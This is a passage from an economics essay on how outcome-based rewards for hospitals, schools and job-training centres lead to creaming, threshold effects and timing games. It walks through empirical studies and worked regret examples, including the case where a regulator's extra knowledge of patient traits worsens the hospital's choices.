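The hospital treats the mild and moderate cases and turns away the severe ones, which gives a regret of 0.14. The regulator has to pay more than £125,000 per survivor before the hospital accepts severe cases, and more than £150,000 before it stops treating mild ones. A published score that brings in a few extra patients may be worth far less than that to the hospital.

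At £150,000, the reward for 300 patients is £8.25 million. The regulator could take some of this back through a fixed charge, like the fee the shop manager paid the retail chain. If the £50,000 loss reflects staff and equipment that other patients could have used, V should include it. The regulator should then pay the full social value of each additional survivor, with no separate fee for each treatment, so that the hospital weighs the same costs and benefits as society.

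Stronger payment is more dangerous when the metric is flawed, but weakening it somewhat doesn't always help. In *Healthcare Mechanisms from Policy-as-Code Search under Strategic Provider Response* (2026), simulated hospitals compete for a pool of bonuses. Their score combines patients' health with penalties for waiting times, rejected patients and costs, so complex care can improve health while lowering the score. The gap between the score and true health was largest at intermediate incentive strengths, so a regulator who chooses a medium-sized bonus out of caution could make the gap worse.

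Wang and colleagues' result also requires that treating one patient doesn't affect another, which isn't true of vaccination. Suppose a clinic has 100 doses. Giving them to pensioners prevents 10 serious infections, all among the pensioners themselves. Giving them to care workers prevents 4 among the workers and another 15 among the people they look after. A clinic rewarded for the total effect on the treated vaccinates the pensioners, because that effect is 10 for pensioners and only 4 for care workers. Vaccinating the care workers would have prevented 19 infections in total, so regret is 9 infections. The proof fails because everyone else's untreated outcomes now depend on whom the clinic vaccinates, so the regulator can no longer subtract them as a constant.

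The regulator could count infections across the whole town and subtract the number expected with no vaccination. That baseline may be hard to estimate if people also respond to one another's behaviour. *Robust Network Targeting with Multiple Nash Equilibria* (2024) studies people linked in a network, where the same treatments can lead to any of several stable patterns of behaviour. Unless the planner assumes which pattern will emerge, the data give only a range for welfare.

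### Why contracts still pay for outcomes

Governments often pay outside organisations for results such as jobs found or children kept out of care. Most of these contracts don't compare the results with an estimate of what would have happened anyway, which leaves them open to "creaming", in which a provider selects the people who are easiest to help. *Setting and measuring outcomes*, a guide from the Government Outcomes Lab, a research centre at Oxford, also warns of "parking", in which a provider enrols people who are hard to help and then gives them little attention.

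The usual explanation for why few outcome-based contracts use counterfactual methods is that the methods are complicated and expensive. In *Why Are Counterfactual Assessment Methods Not Widespread in Outcome-Based Contracts?*, Lazzarini, Cabral and colleagues (2022) suggest that the methods can also weaken the provider's incentive to work. A provider that does a good job may still fail to show an effect, and if it expects to fail, it has less reason to try. Their model predicts this weaker incentive when a programme treats few people and spends little on each.

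Suppose a programme serves 100 job-seekers. On average, 40 would find work if its manager made no effort and 50 would if the manager worked hard. Hard work costs the manager £50,000, and the government offers a bonus of £100,000. The manager works hard only if doing so raises the chance of the bonus by more than 50 percentage points.

| Condition for the bonus | Chance without effort | Chance with effort |
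|---|---|---|
| At least 45 people find work | 18% | 86% |
| Significantly more find work than in a control group of 100 | 2.5% | 29% |
| The same test with 1,000 people in each group | 2.5% | 99% |

The simple target motivates the manager, but the more rigorous test with 100 people doesn't. Using larger groups would solve this, as would spending more on each person if that increases the effect. If effort raised the number of people in work to 60, the test with 100 people would detect it 81% of the time. However, a manager who can recruit people with a 60% chance of finding work anyway is almost certain to reach the simple target of 45 without doing anything.

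The damage in this example comes from the pass mark, so it doesn't contradict the case for the total effect. The government could instead pay £10,000 for each additional job in the estimate, whether or not the difference is statistically significant. The manager would then expect £100,000 with effort and nothing without it, even with only 100 people in each group. The estimate is noisy enough that a hard-working manager would owe the government money about 8% of the time. If the government forgave those debts, effort would still raise expected pay by about £75,000, which is more than the effort costs. A manager who is very averse to risk might still prefer the simple target.

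Lazzarini and colleagues found patterns consistent with their predictions in a database of 350 outcome-based contracts from around the world. This evidence is descriptive and doesn't rule out the usual explanation, since small programmes are also the least able to afford an evaluation. The model also suggests that sponsors may become less likely to use counterfactual methods as they gain experience, which would be odd if unfamiliarity were the main obstacle.

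Interviews in *Why is impact measurement abandoned in practice?* (Hevenstone, Fraser and colleagues, 2022) suggest further reasons. The study covered five European employment programmes financed by social impact bonds, in which investors pay for a service up front and the government repays them if it succeeds. Supporters had hoped that investors' money would make rigorous evaluation essential, but neither the five contracts nor the programmes' evaluations used a counterfactual measure of impact. The researchers had approached all 39 such bonds in Europe, and the few that took part were probably more interested in evidence than the rest.

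The German programme served 69 young people who had lost contact with work, education and public services. One target was to place 20 of them in a job, apprenticeship or education. The investors would earn 1% interest a year if the programme placed 20, but would lose everything if it placed 19. An investor argued that a comparison group was unnecessary because such disadvantaged young people would certainly have stayed out of work without the programme. If that were true, the total outcome and the total effect would be equal. But if 10 of the 69 would have found a place anyway, half of the target would have been met without the programme. A government official said there was no comparison group because the programme had too few participants to produce a statistically significant result, which is the reason Lazzarini and colleagues emphasise.

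In Switzerland, the government planned a randomised trial of a bond-financed programme for refugees, but cancelled the trial and enrolled the control group so that more people could benefit from the bond's generous funding. The same provider's ordinary programme for refugees might have served as a comparison, but the more work-ready refugees went into the bond-financed one.

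## What happened when hospitals, schools and training programmes were scored

In December 1990, New York's health department began publishing each hospital's death rate for coronary bypass surgery, which routes blood around blocked arteries in the heart. It added rates for individual surgeons in 1992, and Pennsylvania published both kinds in November of that year. Both states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were. But these "report cards" measured the average outcome among treated patients, so a surgeon could still improve their score by turning away people who were likely to die.

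*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) gives two reasons why surgeons might avoid sick patients even if they know no more about them than the state's analysts do. Good and bad surgeons get similar results with healthy patients, so a bad surgeon who sticks to them is harder to detect. Results for sick patients are also less predictable, and a few unlucky deaths can damage a reputation more than a lucky run improves it. In a survey the paper cites, 63% of cardiac surgeons reported accepting only healthier candidates for bypass surgery because of the report cards, and 59% of the cardiologists who referred patients to them reported that it had become harder to find surgeons for severely ill patients.

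### Following the patients whom surgeons could not choose

A lower death rate among bypass patients could mean better surgery or healthier patients. To separate the two, Dranove and colleagues followed elderly people admitted to hospital with a heart attack, whether or not they then had surgery. A heart attack is an emergency, and patients nearly always stay at the hospital where they first arrive, so hospitals have little say over which of these patients they treat.

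The study used records from 1987 to 1994 for Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans. It compared changes in New York and Pennsylvania with changes in other states, assuming that the trends would have been the same without report cards. It measured how ill patients already were by the amount spent on their hospital care in the year before admission.

| Average hospital spending in the previous year | 1990 | 1994 | Change |
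|---|---|---|---|
| Bypass patients, New York and Pennsylvania | $4,850 | $4,511 | −7.0% |
| Bypass patients, all other states | $3,657 | $3,660 | +0.1% |
| Heart attack patients, New York and Pennsylvania | $3,110 | $3,373 | +8.5% |
| Heart attack patients, all other states | $2,660 | $2,910 | +9.4% |

The measured severity of heart attack patients' illness changed in much the same way everywhere, but bypass patients were less severely ill after report cards were introduced in two states. After adjusting for differences between hospitals, the severity of bypass patients' illness in those states fell by about 4 to 5% relative to other states.

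Surgeons in the two states also performed more bypasses. The chance that a heart attack patient would have one within a year rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, from an average of 13.1%. The whole increase went to healthier patients, who had not been in hospital the year before. Among the sicker patients, who had been, the rate of angioplasty, in which a doctor opens the artery with a balloon, fell by at least 1.5 points from a base of 8.8%.

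Hospital spending on the average heart attack patient rose by about 4%. Among healthier patients, readmissions for heart failure fell slightly, by 0.2 percentage points. Among sicker patients, they rose by about 2 points, and repeat heart attacks rose by about 0.4 points. For comparison, 9.4% of all heart attack patients in 1994 were readmitted with heart failure and 5.5% with another heart attack. The evidence on deaths is weaker. The study found that mortality among sicker patients rose by 0.8 points when it assumed the New York report cards took effect in 1993, but it found no significant rise when it assumed 1991.

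The report cards also did some good. Teaching hospitals took a growing share of the sickest heart attack patients, which suggests that patients were finding hospitals better suited to them. Dranove and colleagues still conclude that the report cards reduced welfare in the short run, because costs rose and health got worse.

The harm to sicker patients still appears when the comparison is limited to Connecticut, Maryland and New Jersey, although the rise in spending is no longer significant. Missed angioplasties cannot fully explain the size of the harm. Readmissions with heart failure rose by 2 points, more than they would have if every patient who missed an angioplasty had been readmitted. Dranove and colleagues point to delays in treatment, which they observed, and to other changes in care, which they could not.

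### Studies that found better surgery

Earlier studies of New York had concluded that the report cards greatly improved care. Dranove and colleagues reproduced that result when they looked only at bypass patients, as those studies had. They found that deaths within a year fell by about one percentage point relative to other states, but they attribute the fall to the choice of patients for surgery.

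An invented example shows how this can happen. A hospital sees 80 healthier patients, 2% of whom die with or without surgery, and 50 sicker ones, 10% of whom die with surgery and 20% without. At first it operates on 50 from each group. After the report card appears, it operates on all 80 healthier patients and only 20 of the sicker ones. Its surgical death rate drops from 6% to 3.6%, but expected deaths among all 130 patients rise from 6.6 to 9.6.

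Scoring may still improve care even when it also leads to selection. Some poorly rated hospitals changed how they cared for patients, and highly rated ones gained market share. Kolstad's *Information and Quality When Motivation Is Intrinsic* (2013) examines how Pennsylvania's surgeons responded to learning how they compared with their peers. A surgeon who cared only about income would respond to the report card only as far as it affected demand. Kolstad found that surgeons responded four times as strongly to information that was new to them and unrelated to demand as they did to profit incentives.

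Both findings can be true because Kolstad studied whether surgeons performed better, while Dranove and colleagues studied what happened to everyone who might have needed surgery. A surgeon can improve their technique and still turn away the riskiest patients. The Medicare data also end about two years after Pennsylvania's first report card, too soon for weak surgeons to leave the field or for others to retrain. Dranove and colleagues acknowledge that the long-run benefits could be large.

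Dranove and colleagues also suggest scoring hospitals on everyone who arrives with an illness, not only on those who have surgery. California and Wisconsin published death rates by illness during the study period. The researchers found no robust sign of selection there, and readmissions for heart failure fell by 0.6 points relative to states without report cards. This supports the idea only weakly, because those reports used cruder data that probably had little influence on doctors.

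### Job training and the value of a quick score

The Job Training Partnership Act of 1982 paid for more than 620 local centres across the United States to train disadvantaged workers. The programme aimed to raise their long-run earnings, but the government scored centres on trainees' employment and wages at the end of training. Centres that beat their targets received modest budget increases. The targets were adjusted for local unemployment and the kinds of people enrolled, but the scores still measured trainees' employment and wages rather than their gains from training.

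A randomised trial at 16 of the centres made it possible to check the scores against the programme's actual effects. The trial assigned accepted applicants to the programme or to a control group that had to wait 18 months to enrol. In *Do Short-Run Performance Measures Predict Long-Run Impacts?*, Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2011) divided the adults into 43 overlapping groups by characteristics such as education, race and work history. They estimated the effect of training on each group and checked whether the groups with the best scores had gained the most.

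The training programme's scores did not reliably predict its effects. Among women, each extra dollar of average hourly wage on leaving the programme was associated with an earnings gain $578 smaller over 18 months, although this estimate is imprecise. The women's employment scores were negatively related to the programme's effects in seven of eight comparisons. The men's employment scores did somewhat better, with three positive relationships significant at the 10% level, but a fourth was significant and negative. No score explained more than 13% of the variation in effects between groups for either sex.

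A centre that picked the trainees most likely to score well would therefore have picked neither those who gained most nor those who gained least, so creaming may have done little harm. To estimate the harm, Heckman and colleagues assumed that training does not change anyone's rank in the earnings distribution, so that the median trainee would have been the median earner in the control group. On that assumption, the poorest fifth of women gained nothing, because they had no earnings with or without training. From there up to the 90th percentile, the gain was fairly steady at about $800 over 18 months, so choosing the better earners within that range would have done little good or harm.

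Favouring some groups of applicants over others would have been efficient in some cases and wasteful in others. Women on welfare gained more than other women on two of the four measures, so avoiding them would have been wasteful. Men who already had a job when they applied gained more over 18 months than men outside the labour force, which would have justified favouring them. Only five of 32 such tests found significant differences, and most of the estimates are too imprecise to guide selection. Heckman and colleagues doubt that caseworkers could have known more about who would benefit, since they rarely learned how trainees fared years later.

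The study covers people whom the centres had already accepted, which at one site was only about a third of applicants, so any creaming that kept the others out could have had different effects. The study also can't show whether being scored made staff work harder or more sensibly. If it did, scoring could have raised everyone's gains even though the scores were poor at identifying who gained most.

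### Choosing when a trainee counts

The scores depended on when a centre closed a trainee's case. Under an earlier programme, centres had kept some cases open for two or three years after last contact, which kept failures out of the figures. The government responded by requiring centres to close the case of anyone who had received no services for 90 days (Courty and Marschke 2003, *Making Government Accountable*).

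Centres closed a case at once if the trainee had a job when training ended. Otherwise they waited up to 90 days, closing it on the day the trainee found work or when time ran out. This timing raised the average employment rate from 47.0% to 58.3%, according to Heckman, Heinrich and colleagues (2011) in *The Performance of Performance Standards*, an edited volume on the programme.

A caseworker who was still patiently helping people find jobs might have produced the same pattern, but patience is a harder way to explain what happened at the end of the financial year. Suppose a centre must reach an employment rate of 64% to earn a bonus. It has closed 100 cases and has 20 unemployed trainees still within their 90 days.

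| Employed among the first 100 | Unemployed cases to close this year | Final rate |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | All 20 | 66.7% |
| 70 | 9 | 64.2% |
| 60 | All 20 | 50% |

Courty and Marschke found that training centres closed the cases of unemployed trainees, which counted as failures, sooner when the centre was far above or far below its target than when it was near it. A centre far above the target can count all of its failures now and still meet it. One that has already missed the target loses nothing more by counting them, and doesn't carry them into the next year. Only a centre just above the target has a reason to delay counting some. A trainee's need for help has no obvious connection with how close the centre is to its target.

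Courty and Marschke (2004), in *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives*, conclude that moving failures from one year to the next damaged the programme's real purpose. The centres that did it most had the smallest earnings gains per trainee. Centres were also more likely to cut training short in June, the last month of the financial year, and people who trained in that month gained less. Badly run centres may both train people poorly and spend more time on their figures, which could explain the difference between centres. The June results are more persuasive because they concern the timing itself.

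In 1990 the government replaced the old scores with measures of employment and earnings over the three months after a case closed. When Courty and Marschke surveyed administrators at the centres from the trial, nine of the eleven who answered this part said that staff had begun to monitor former trainees until the three months ended. Some centres paid for childcare, transport or clothing during those months, and caseworkers pressed employers to keep people on. After the third month, no centre contacted them again. Some of this help may have led to lasting jobs, but in the trial data, outcomes three months after leaving usually predicted the programme's long-run effects even less well than outcomes on the day of leaving.

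### Pupils near the pass mark

While the training centres' target was a threshold for the whole organisation, American schools faced a threshold for each child under No Child Left Behind, a federal law signed in 2002 that judged schools by the share of pupils who reached a "proficient" score. If the pass mark is 60 and extra tuition adds 5 points, tutoring a pupil who would have scored 58 raises the school's pass rate, but tutoring one who would have scored 30 or 90 does not, even though all three learn the same amount.

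Neal and Schanzenbach (2010), in *Left Behind by Design*, tested this prediction in Chicago. They compared fifth graders who took the state test in 2002, after the law had raised the stakes, with fifth graders who took it in 2001 and had similar third-grade scores. Reading and mathematics scores rose for pupils in the middle of the distribution. The weakest pupils did no better than before, and the evidence of gains among the strongest was mixed.

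Incentives may not explain this pattern. The weakest pupils could be the hardest to help whatever the incentive, or something else could have changed between the two years. Neal and Schanzenbach found a related pattern among sixth graders after Chicago introduced its own accountability system in 1996, which makes it less likely that the first result was peculiar to 2002. The 1996 case is a weaker test of how schools respond, because sixth graders with low scores could now be held back a year, which gave them their own reason to work harder. Neither comparison includes direct observation of how teachers spent their time.

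The threshold comes from the reward function, not the test. If a school were paid for each pupil's progress, measured for example by the pupil's percentile among others with similar past scores, it would have a reason to help all three of the pupils above. Students also respond to thresholds. Heckman and colleagues describe a study by Oettinger, which found that undergraduates' results cluster just above grade boundaries.

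Brian Jacob's work on Chicago's 1996 school reform, summarised by Heckman and colleagues, found sharp rises in mathematics and reading scores. But schools also placed more children in special education, made more repeat a year pre-emptively and shifted effort away from science and social studies, which carried lower stakes. In a British trial of team bonuses at Jobcentre Plus, the public employment agency, job placements rose but measures of quality hardly changed. Both results fit the model of an agent who moves effort towards the tasks that the metric records best.

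### From transplant survival to the number of transplants

The United States has scored kidney transplant centres in two quite different ways. From 2007, Medicare required that one-year survival of both patients and transplanted kidneys not fall too far below the level expected for a centre's cases. A centre that failed risked losing Medicare's approval, which most centres depend on. Like the bypass report cards, the measure covered only people who received the operation, so a centre's score was unaffected if someone died on the waiting list after it had declined several imperfect kidneys.

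Many transplant doctors worried that this made centres too cautious about older donors and sicker recipients. Schold and colleagues (2013), in *Association of Center Performance Evaluations and Kidney Transplant Volume in the United States*, found that centres with a poor evaluation went on to perform fewer transplants, while other centres grew. This fits the worry, but a centre with bad results might also shrink because patients and insurers leave, or because it sensibly stops attempting cases it handles badly. Snyder and colleagues (2016) found no evidence that using high-risk kidneys worsened a centre's risk-adjusted evaluation. If so, centres that refused such kidneys were trying to avoid a penalty that largely did not exist. They may also have feared a run of bad luck, as surgeons did under the report cards.

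In 2019, Medicare stopped using the survival requirement to renew transplant centres' approval. Its Increasing Organ Transplant Access Model, a six-year payment experiment, began on 1 July 2025. Under the rule issued in 2024, each hospital gets a score out of 100. Up to 60 points depend on how many adult kidney transplants the hospital performs compared with a target based on its own past volume. Another 20 depend on how readily it accepts the organs offered to it, and the last 20 on how many transplanted kidneys keep working.

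A hospital that scores above 60 receives a bonus for each transplant covered by traditional Medicare, rising to $15,000 at a perfect score. A hospital that scored 80 and performed 100 such transplants would receive $7,500 for each, or $750,000 in total. A hospital that scores from 41 to 59 receives no bonus and owes no penalty. From the second year, a hospital that scores below 41 owes Medicare up to $2,000 per transplant.

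A count of transplants is closer to a total than an average, so a hospital no longer improves its main score by refusing a difficult case. But a transplant that adds ten years of life counts the same as one that adds a few months. The count is a good guide only where almost everyone who receives a kidney does better than they would have on dialysis. Survival makes up only a fifth of the score, so the hospital has a weaker reason to turn down a transplant that is likely to fail. The payment also stays the same across some ranges of scores, so a hospital that expects to score 45 earns nothing extra by reaching 55. Ranges like this led training centres to shift their failures between years.

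The model is unusually well suited to evaluation because Medicare drew donation areas at random and required every eligible hospital in them, 103 in total, to take part. Researchers can therefore compare these hospitals with those in the areas that were not drawn. To avoid the mistake of the early bypass studies, they should follow everyone on the waiting list, including patients who never receive a kidney.

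### Predictions that still lack a field test

The bypass study supports the prediction of creaming, Chicago's schools show the effect of a threshold, and the training centres show agents choosing when their results count. None of these programmes rewarded an estimated total effect, so they don't test whether that reward would have worked better. One obstacle to such a reward is the time and money needed to estimate the effect. The randomised trial of job training covered only 16 centres, took seven years and cost more than $21 million, which is far too slow and expensive for an annual bonus.

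The studies also don't measure regret, which is the gap between actual results and what the best feasible policy would have achieved. Dranove and colleagues instead compare patients' results with what they would have been without report cards. Doctors may have been operating on the wrong patients before 1990 too, and if so, the regret under report cards was larger than the harm the study found.

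## When the agent knows more about each case than the evaluator

New York and Pennsylvania adjusted surgeons' death rates for how ill their patients were, but a surgeon who examines a patient learns things that no state database records. Dranove and colleagues wrote that providers might use this knowledge to choose patients who would improve their ranking. Rewarding the total effect doesn't remove this opportunity, even if the regulator's estimate of untreated survival is correct on average for every kind of patient the regulator can distinguish.

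Suppose 100 patients have the same age and diagnosis, and the regulator knows from a trial that 70% of such patients survive untreated. The surgeon can also see that half are robust and half are frail.

| Patients | Survival if untreated | Survival if treated | True effect | Reward (treated survival minus 0.70) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | 0.95 | 0.93 | −0.02 | 0.23 |
| Frail | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.20 | −0.05 |

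The hospital operates on the robust patients, which leads to one more death than not operating, and turns away the frail ones, ten of whom it could have saved. Regret is 11 lives, or 0.11 per patient. The estimate of 0.70 is too low for the robust patients and too high for the frail ones, and only the hospital can tell the two groups apart.

### How much private knowledge can cost

Write X for the traits the regulator sees and U for those that only the hospital sees. Wang and colleagues measure the hospital's advantage by

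γ = E|μ₀(X, U) − μ₀(X)|,

which is the average gap between a patient's expected untreated outcome given all the traits and given only the regulator's. In the example, γ is 0.25. Apart from a constant, the expected reward per patient is within γ of V for every policy, so the 2ε bound applies with ε = γ, and regret is at most 2γ.

A closer count halves this bound. Let δ = μ₀(X, U) − μ₀(X), which is the amount by which the reward for treating a patient exceeds the true effect, and let π\* be the best feasible policy. The hospital prefers π^w to π\* under the reward τ + δ, so

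R(π^w) = E[(π\* − π^w)τ] ≤ E[(π^w − π\*)δ] ≤ E|δ| = γ.

Errors matter only for patients whom the two policies treat differently, and each of those patients counts once.

Wang and colleagues construct a family of examples in which regret can be made as close to γ as one likes. Half of the patients have U = 1 and half have U = 0, and X carries no information about outcomes. Patients with U = 1 have a health score of −α if untreated and 0 if treated, while patients with U = 0 score α if untreated and β if treated. The figures below use α = 1 and β = 0.2.

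| Group | Untreated | Treated | True effect | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U = 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| U = 0 | 1 | 0.2 | −0.8 | 0.2 |

The average untreated outcome is 0, so the reward equals the treated outcome. The hospital treats the second group and makes those patients worse off, for a value of −0.4 per patient relative to treating nobody. Treating only the first group would have been worth 0.5, so regret is 0.9, and γ is 1. The hospital is indifferent about treating the first group. Regret would fall to 0.4 if it treated both groups, but if the first group's treated outcome were slightly below 0, the hospital would prefer not to treat them. As β shrinks towards 0, regret approaches 1.

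Private knowledge about *treated* outcomes does no harm. If a surgeon can tell which patients will respond well to an operation, but all of them would fare equally badly without it, γ is zero and the surgeon's knowledge helps everyone. γ depends on how much the hidden traits add to the regulator's prediction of untreated outcomes. In Wang and colleagues' example of heart disease, smoking matters far more than moderate drinking, so a regulator who knows only whether patients smoke loses little. Sex hormones and diabetes compound each other's effects on the heart, so γ could be large if the regulator knows about only one of them.

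### Baselines drawn from the hospital's own patients

Without a trial, the regulator may estimate untreated survival from the patients the hospital turned away, which lets the hospital influence the estimate. If the hospital treats only the robust patients in the first example, the untreated ones are all frail, and the estimate falls from 0.70 to 0.45. The hospital then earns 0.48 for each robust patient, even though treatment harms them. If it treated only the frail, as it should, the estimate would rise to 0.95 and the hospital would lose 0.30 on each patient treated.

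A small γ no longer guarantees a small regret. Suppose 99 of 100 similar patients have a 95% chance of surviving untreated, and one is certain to die with or without treatment. Treatment cuts the 99 patients' chance to 50%. Since nearly everyone is alike, γ is only about 0.02. But if the hospital treats the 99 and leaves the dying patient as the only comparison, estimated untreated survival is zero and each treatment earns a reward of 0.50. Regret is about 0.45. If the estimate came from an outside trial instead, the hospital would treat nobody.

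Wang and colleagues therefore need a stronger condition. For each patient, they take the largest gap between that patient's expected untreated outcome and that of anyone who looks the same to the regulator. Regret is at most twice the average of these gaps, γ_max. Here γ_max is 0.95, because a single unusual patient can mislead the regulator about all the others. The hospital must also leave some patients of every visible kind untreated so that the regulator has a comparison, and forcing it to do so may be unethical.

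### Stroke patients and horses

Wang and colleagues simulated hospitals' choices to see how large the regret might be in practice. They used records of 7,264 people from a stroke trial and a dataset of 300 horses with colic. The stroke patients received either aspirin alone or aspirin with a high dose of heparin, and the outcome was a score from −4 to 3 that covered death, recovery and side effects. The horses either had surgery or did not, and scored 1 if they lived and −1 if they died. For each dataset, the researchers fitted a model that predicted treated and untreated outcomes from 20 traits, all of which the simulated hospital knew, and they took the model's predictions as the truth.

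| Reward | Stroke patients treated | Regret | Horses treated | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average treated outcome | 0.01% | 0.025 | 19% | 0.148 |
| Total effect, regulator knows all traits | 19% | 0 | 24% | 0 |
| Total effect, regulator knows no traits | 48% | 0.074 | 62% | 0.048 |
| Total effect, regulator knows age and sex (age only for horses) | 50% | 0.089 | 62% | 0.048 |

On the stroke data, the total-effect reward did worse than the crude average when the regulator knew little. But the average did well only because it led the hospital to treat almost nobody, which is nearly right for a drug that helps few patients, and only slightly. On the horse data, where surgery mattered more, the average had three times the regret of the total-effect reward with a poorly informed regulator.

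Regret rose on the stroke data when the regulator learned patients' age and sex, and on the horse data when it learned any one of several traits. Larger sets of traits worked better. When the regulator learned the traits in order of importance, regret on the stroke data dropped significantly before the regulator knew half of them. On the horse data, regret was close to zero after a few traits, but that dataset is so small that two blood and pulse readings nearly identify each animal.

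These results depend on the fitted models. The vets did not assign surgery to horses at random, so the estimated effect of surgery may partly reflect their reasons for choosing it. The stroke trial was randomised, but it found no significant benefit from heparin, and the linear model explains only about a quarter of the variation in outcomes.

### Why another trait can make things worse

Learning patients' ages can leave a regulator worse off, as in this invented example with four equally common groups of patients. Treatment raises young patients' survival by 0.05 and lowers old patients' survival by the same amount. Only the hospital knows who is frail.

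| Group | Untreated | Treated | Reward without age | Reward with age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old and frail | 0.50 | 0.45 | −0.25 | −0.15 |
| Old and robust | 0.70 | 0.65 | −0.05 | 0.05 |
| Young and frail | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| Young and robust | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

If the regulator ignores age, it subtracts 0.70 for every patient. The hospital then treats only the young patients, and regret is zero. If the regulator uses age, it subtracts 0.60 for old patients and 0.80 for young ones. This halves the mean squared error of the estimate, but the hospital now treats only the robust patients, and regret rises to 0.025.

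When the estimates don't account for age, two errors cancel in the middle groups. Being old lowers a robust patient's untreated survival by 0.10 and being robust raises it by 0.10, so 0.70 is exactly right. Correcting for age removes only one of these errors. The estimates for the other two groups are badly wrong without age, but their errors push the hospital towards the right choice.

Statisticians face a similar problem when they correct for confounding. Steiner and Kim (2016), in *The Mechanics of Omitted Variable Bias*, show that adjusting for one of two confounders need not reduce the bias, because the two biases may have been offsetting each other. Adjustment can also magnify the bias that remains. Suppose patients who live near a hospital are more likely to have surgery, and so are patients who are sicker in ways the data don't record. Among patients who live equally far away, hidden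 illness accounts for more of the variation in who has surgery, so comparing them gives a more biased estimate of surgery's effect than comparing all patients. Pearl (2012), in *On a Class of Bias-Amplifying Variables that Endanger Effect Estimates*, shows that in linear models, adjusting for a trait that affects the outcome only through treatment multiplies the bias by 1/(1 − c²), where c is the trait's correlation with treatment. With c = 0.8, the bias nearly triples. Ding, VanderWeele and Robins (2017), in *Instrumental variables as bias amplifiers with general outcome and confounding*, extend the analysis beyond linear models.

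Wang and colleagues call their finding regret amplification, by analogy. The analogy is loose because their estimate is unbiased for every kind of patient the regulator can observe, and the harm comes from the hospital's response.

Something similar happened when Medicare changed how it pays private insurers. Insurers receive a fixed sum for each member, and until 2004 it depended on little more than age, sex and county, so they did best by enrolling healthy people. Medicare then added more than seventy health conditions to the formula. *How does risk selection respond to risk adjustment?*, by Brown, Duggan and colleagues, found that insurers began enrolling people with worse recorded health who cost less than the formula predicted. Hispanic members had previously cost about $1,200 less than Medicare paid for them, but under the new formula those with a history of heart failure cost $3,500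 less. Overpayments did not fall, and the estimates suggest they rose.

Their explanation is that sick people's costs vary more. Suppose a healthy person costs 5, a cancer patient in remission 6 and one in chemotherapy 13. If Medicare pays the average of 8 for everyone, an insurer gains most from the healthy person, for whom Medicare overpays by 3. If Medicare instead pays 5 for healthy people and 9.5 for cancer patients, the insurer looks for patients in remission, for whom Medicare overpays by 3.5.

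### The informativeness principle

All this seems to contradict one of the best-known results in contract theory. Holmström (1979) proved in *Moral hazard and observability* that an additional signal improves a contract if and only if it carries information about the agent's action beyond what the result already reveals. For example, if a repairman's pay depends on how long a machine runs, the employer can improve the contract by also basing pay on whether the part that failed was one the repairman maintains. But if a driver's care affects the chance of an accident and not its severity, the size of the damage adds no information about care, so a risk-neutral insurer should charge the same deductible for every accident.

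Even a very noisy signal can have value. The employer can pay slightly more after readings that are more likely when the agent works hard, and slightly less after other readings. A small enough adjustment improves incentives and adds almost no risk.

The two results are compatible because Holmström's principal can rewrite the whole contract, while the regulator in the simulations keeps one formula and puts every known trait into it. A principal who can choose any rule can always ignore a signal, so having it can't make the best contract worse. In the example with four groups, the regulator can learn everyone's age, keep subtracting 0.70 and have no regret. Holmström himself noted that an informative signal may not help within a restricted class of contracts, such as linear ones.

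Holmström's theorem concerns how hard an agent works, not which cases it selects. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), Holmström warns against fully removing the effect of oil prices from oil executives' pay. The price is informative about how much of a company's profit was luck, but executives whose pay did not depend on it would make worse investment decisions.

Being able to choose any contract doesn't always solve the problem. In the first example, the regulator wants the hospital to treat frail patients, 65% of whom survive the operation, and not robust ones, 93% of whom do. If the payment for each operation depends only on whether the patient survives, the regulator can achieve this only by paying more when the patient dies. The regulator needs either better information or to score a different group of patients.

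### What an evaluator can do

Where it is feasible, scoring the hospital on everyone who arrives, treated or not, avoids the problem whatever the hospital privately knows.

A regulator who can't follow the patients a hospital rejects should choose traits by how including them would change the hospital's decisions. For causal studies, Pearl advises ranking traits by how much they matter to the outcome instead of how well they predict treatment, and Wang and colleagues suggest using approximate values of γ in a similar way. Neither ranking rules out a loss like the one in the four-group example, where γ is 0.10 with or without age. It is safer to simulate the hospital's response with and without each trait, using detailed records from a sample of hospitals. Wang and colleagues question Medicare's use of age-specific transplant rates to assess organ procurement organisations, because including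 age alone may make matters worse.

Audits can reveal U directly. Holmström points out that a principal can save money by investigating only bad results or a random sample. Investigating only deaths would work poorly, since most of the robust patients who had needless operations survive. Random checks work better but require large penalties. If the regulator pays £100,000 per additional survivor, the hospital expects £23,000 for each needless operation on a robust patient. If auditors check one case in twenty, the penalty must exceed £460,000 to deter these operations. They must also examine patients whom the hospital turned away, or it will still have no reason to treat the frail.

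Randomly assigning some patients to treatment or no treatment, where that is ethical, gives the regulator a baseline the hospital can't manipulate. The hospital can still select among the rest, but the baseline can expose the selection. In the first example, 70% of the randomly untreated patients would survive, against 45% of those the hospital chose not to treat, so the hospital is turning away the patients who are least likely to survive without treatment.

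The regulator can also design the reward for the worst case. Wang and colleagues suggest adapting policy learning methods that allow for unobserved confounding, but they don't derive such a reward. One simple version subtracts the highest untreated outcome that any patient with the same observed characteristics could plausibly have. The reward never exceeds the true effect, so the hospital gains nothing from harmful treatment, but it also has less reason to provide some useful treatment. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, this rule subtracts 1, the hospital treats nobody, and regret falls from 0.9 to 0.5. In the example with robust and frail patients, it subtracts 0.95, and regret falls only from 0.11 to 0.10, because the hospital stops harming the robust patients but still turns away the frail ones.

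## Learning about new metrics from the agents being evaluated

A regulator can only consider traits it knows about. A surgeon may know that a grip test identifies frail patients, while the regulator has never thought of recording grip strength. In *Relying on the Metrics of Evaluated Agents*, Wang, Jordan and colleagues (2024) ask when an agent gains by telling its evaluator that such a metric exists. In their example, a university wants a government funder to know how many low-income students it enrols, since that suggests higher costs, but not how much money it expects from private donors.

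### One price for tasks of unknown cost

As in Laffont and Tirole's model, the agent has private information about its costs, but here it only decides whether to do a task. The principal values the task at b and offers a price p. The agent then learns its cost, C, and does the task if C is below p. This happens with probability F(p), so the principal expects to gain (b − p)F(p). With a higher price, the principal gets more tasks done but also pays more for tasks the agent would have done at a lower price.

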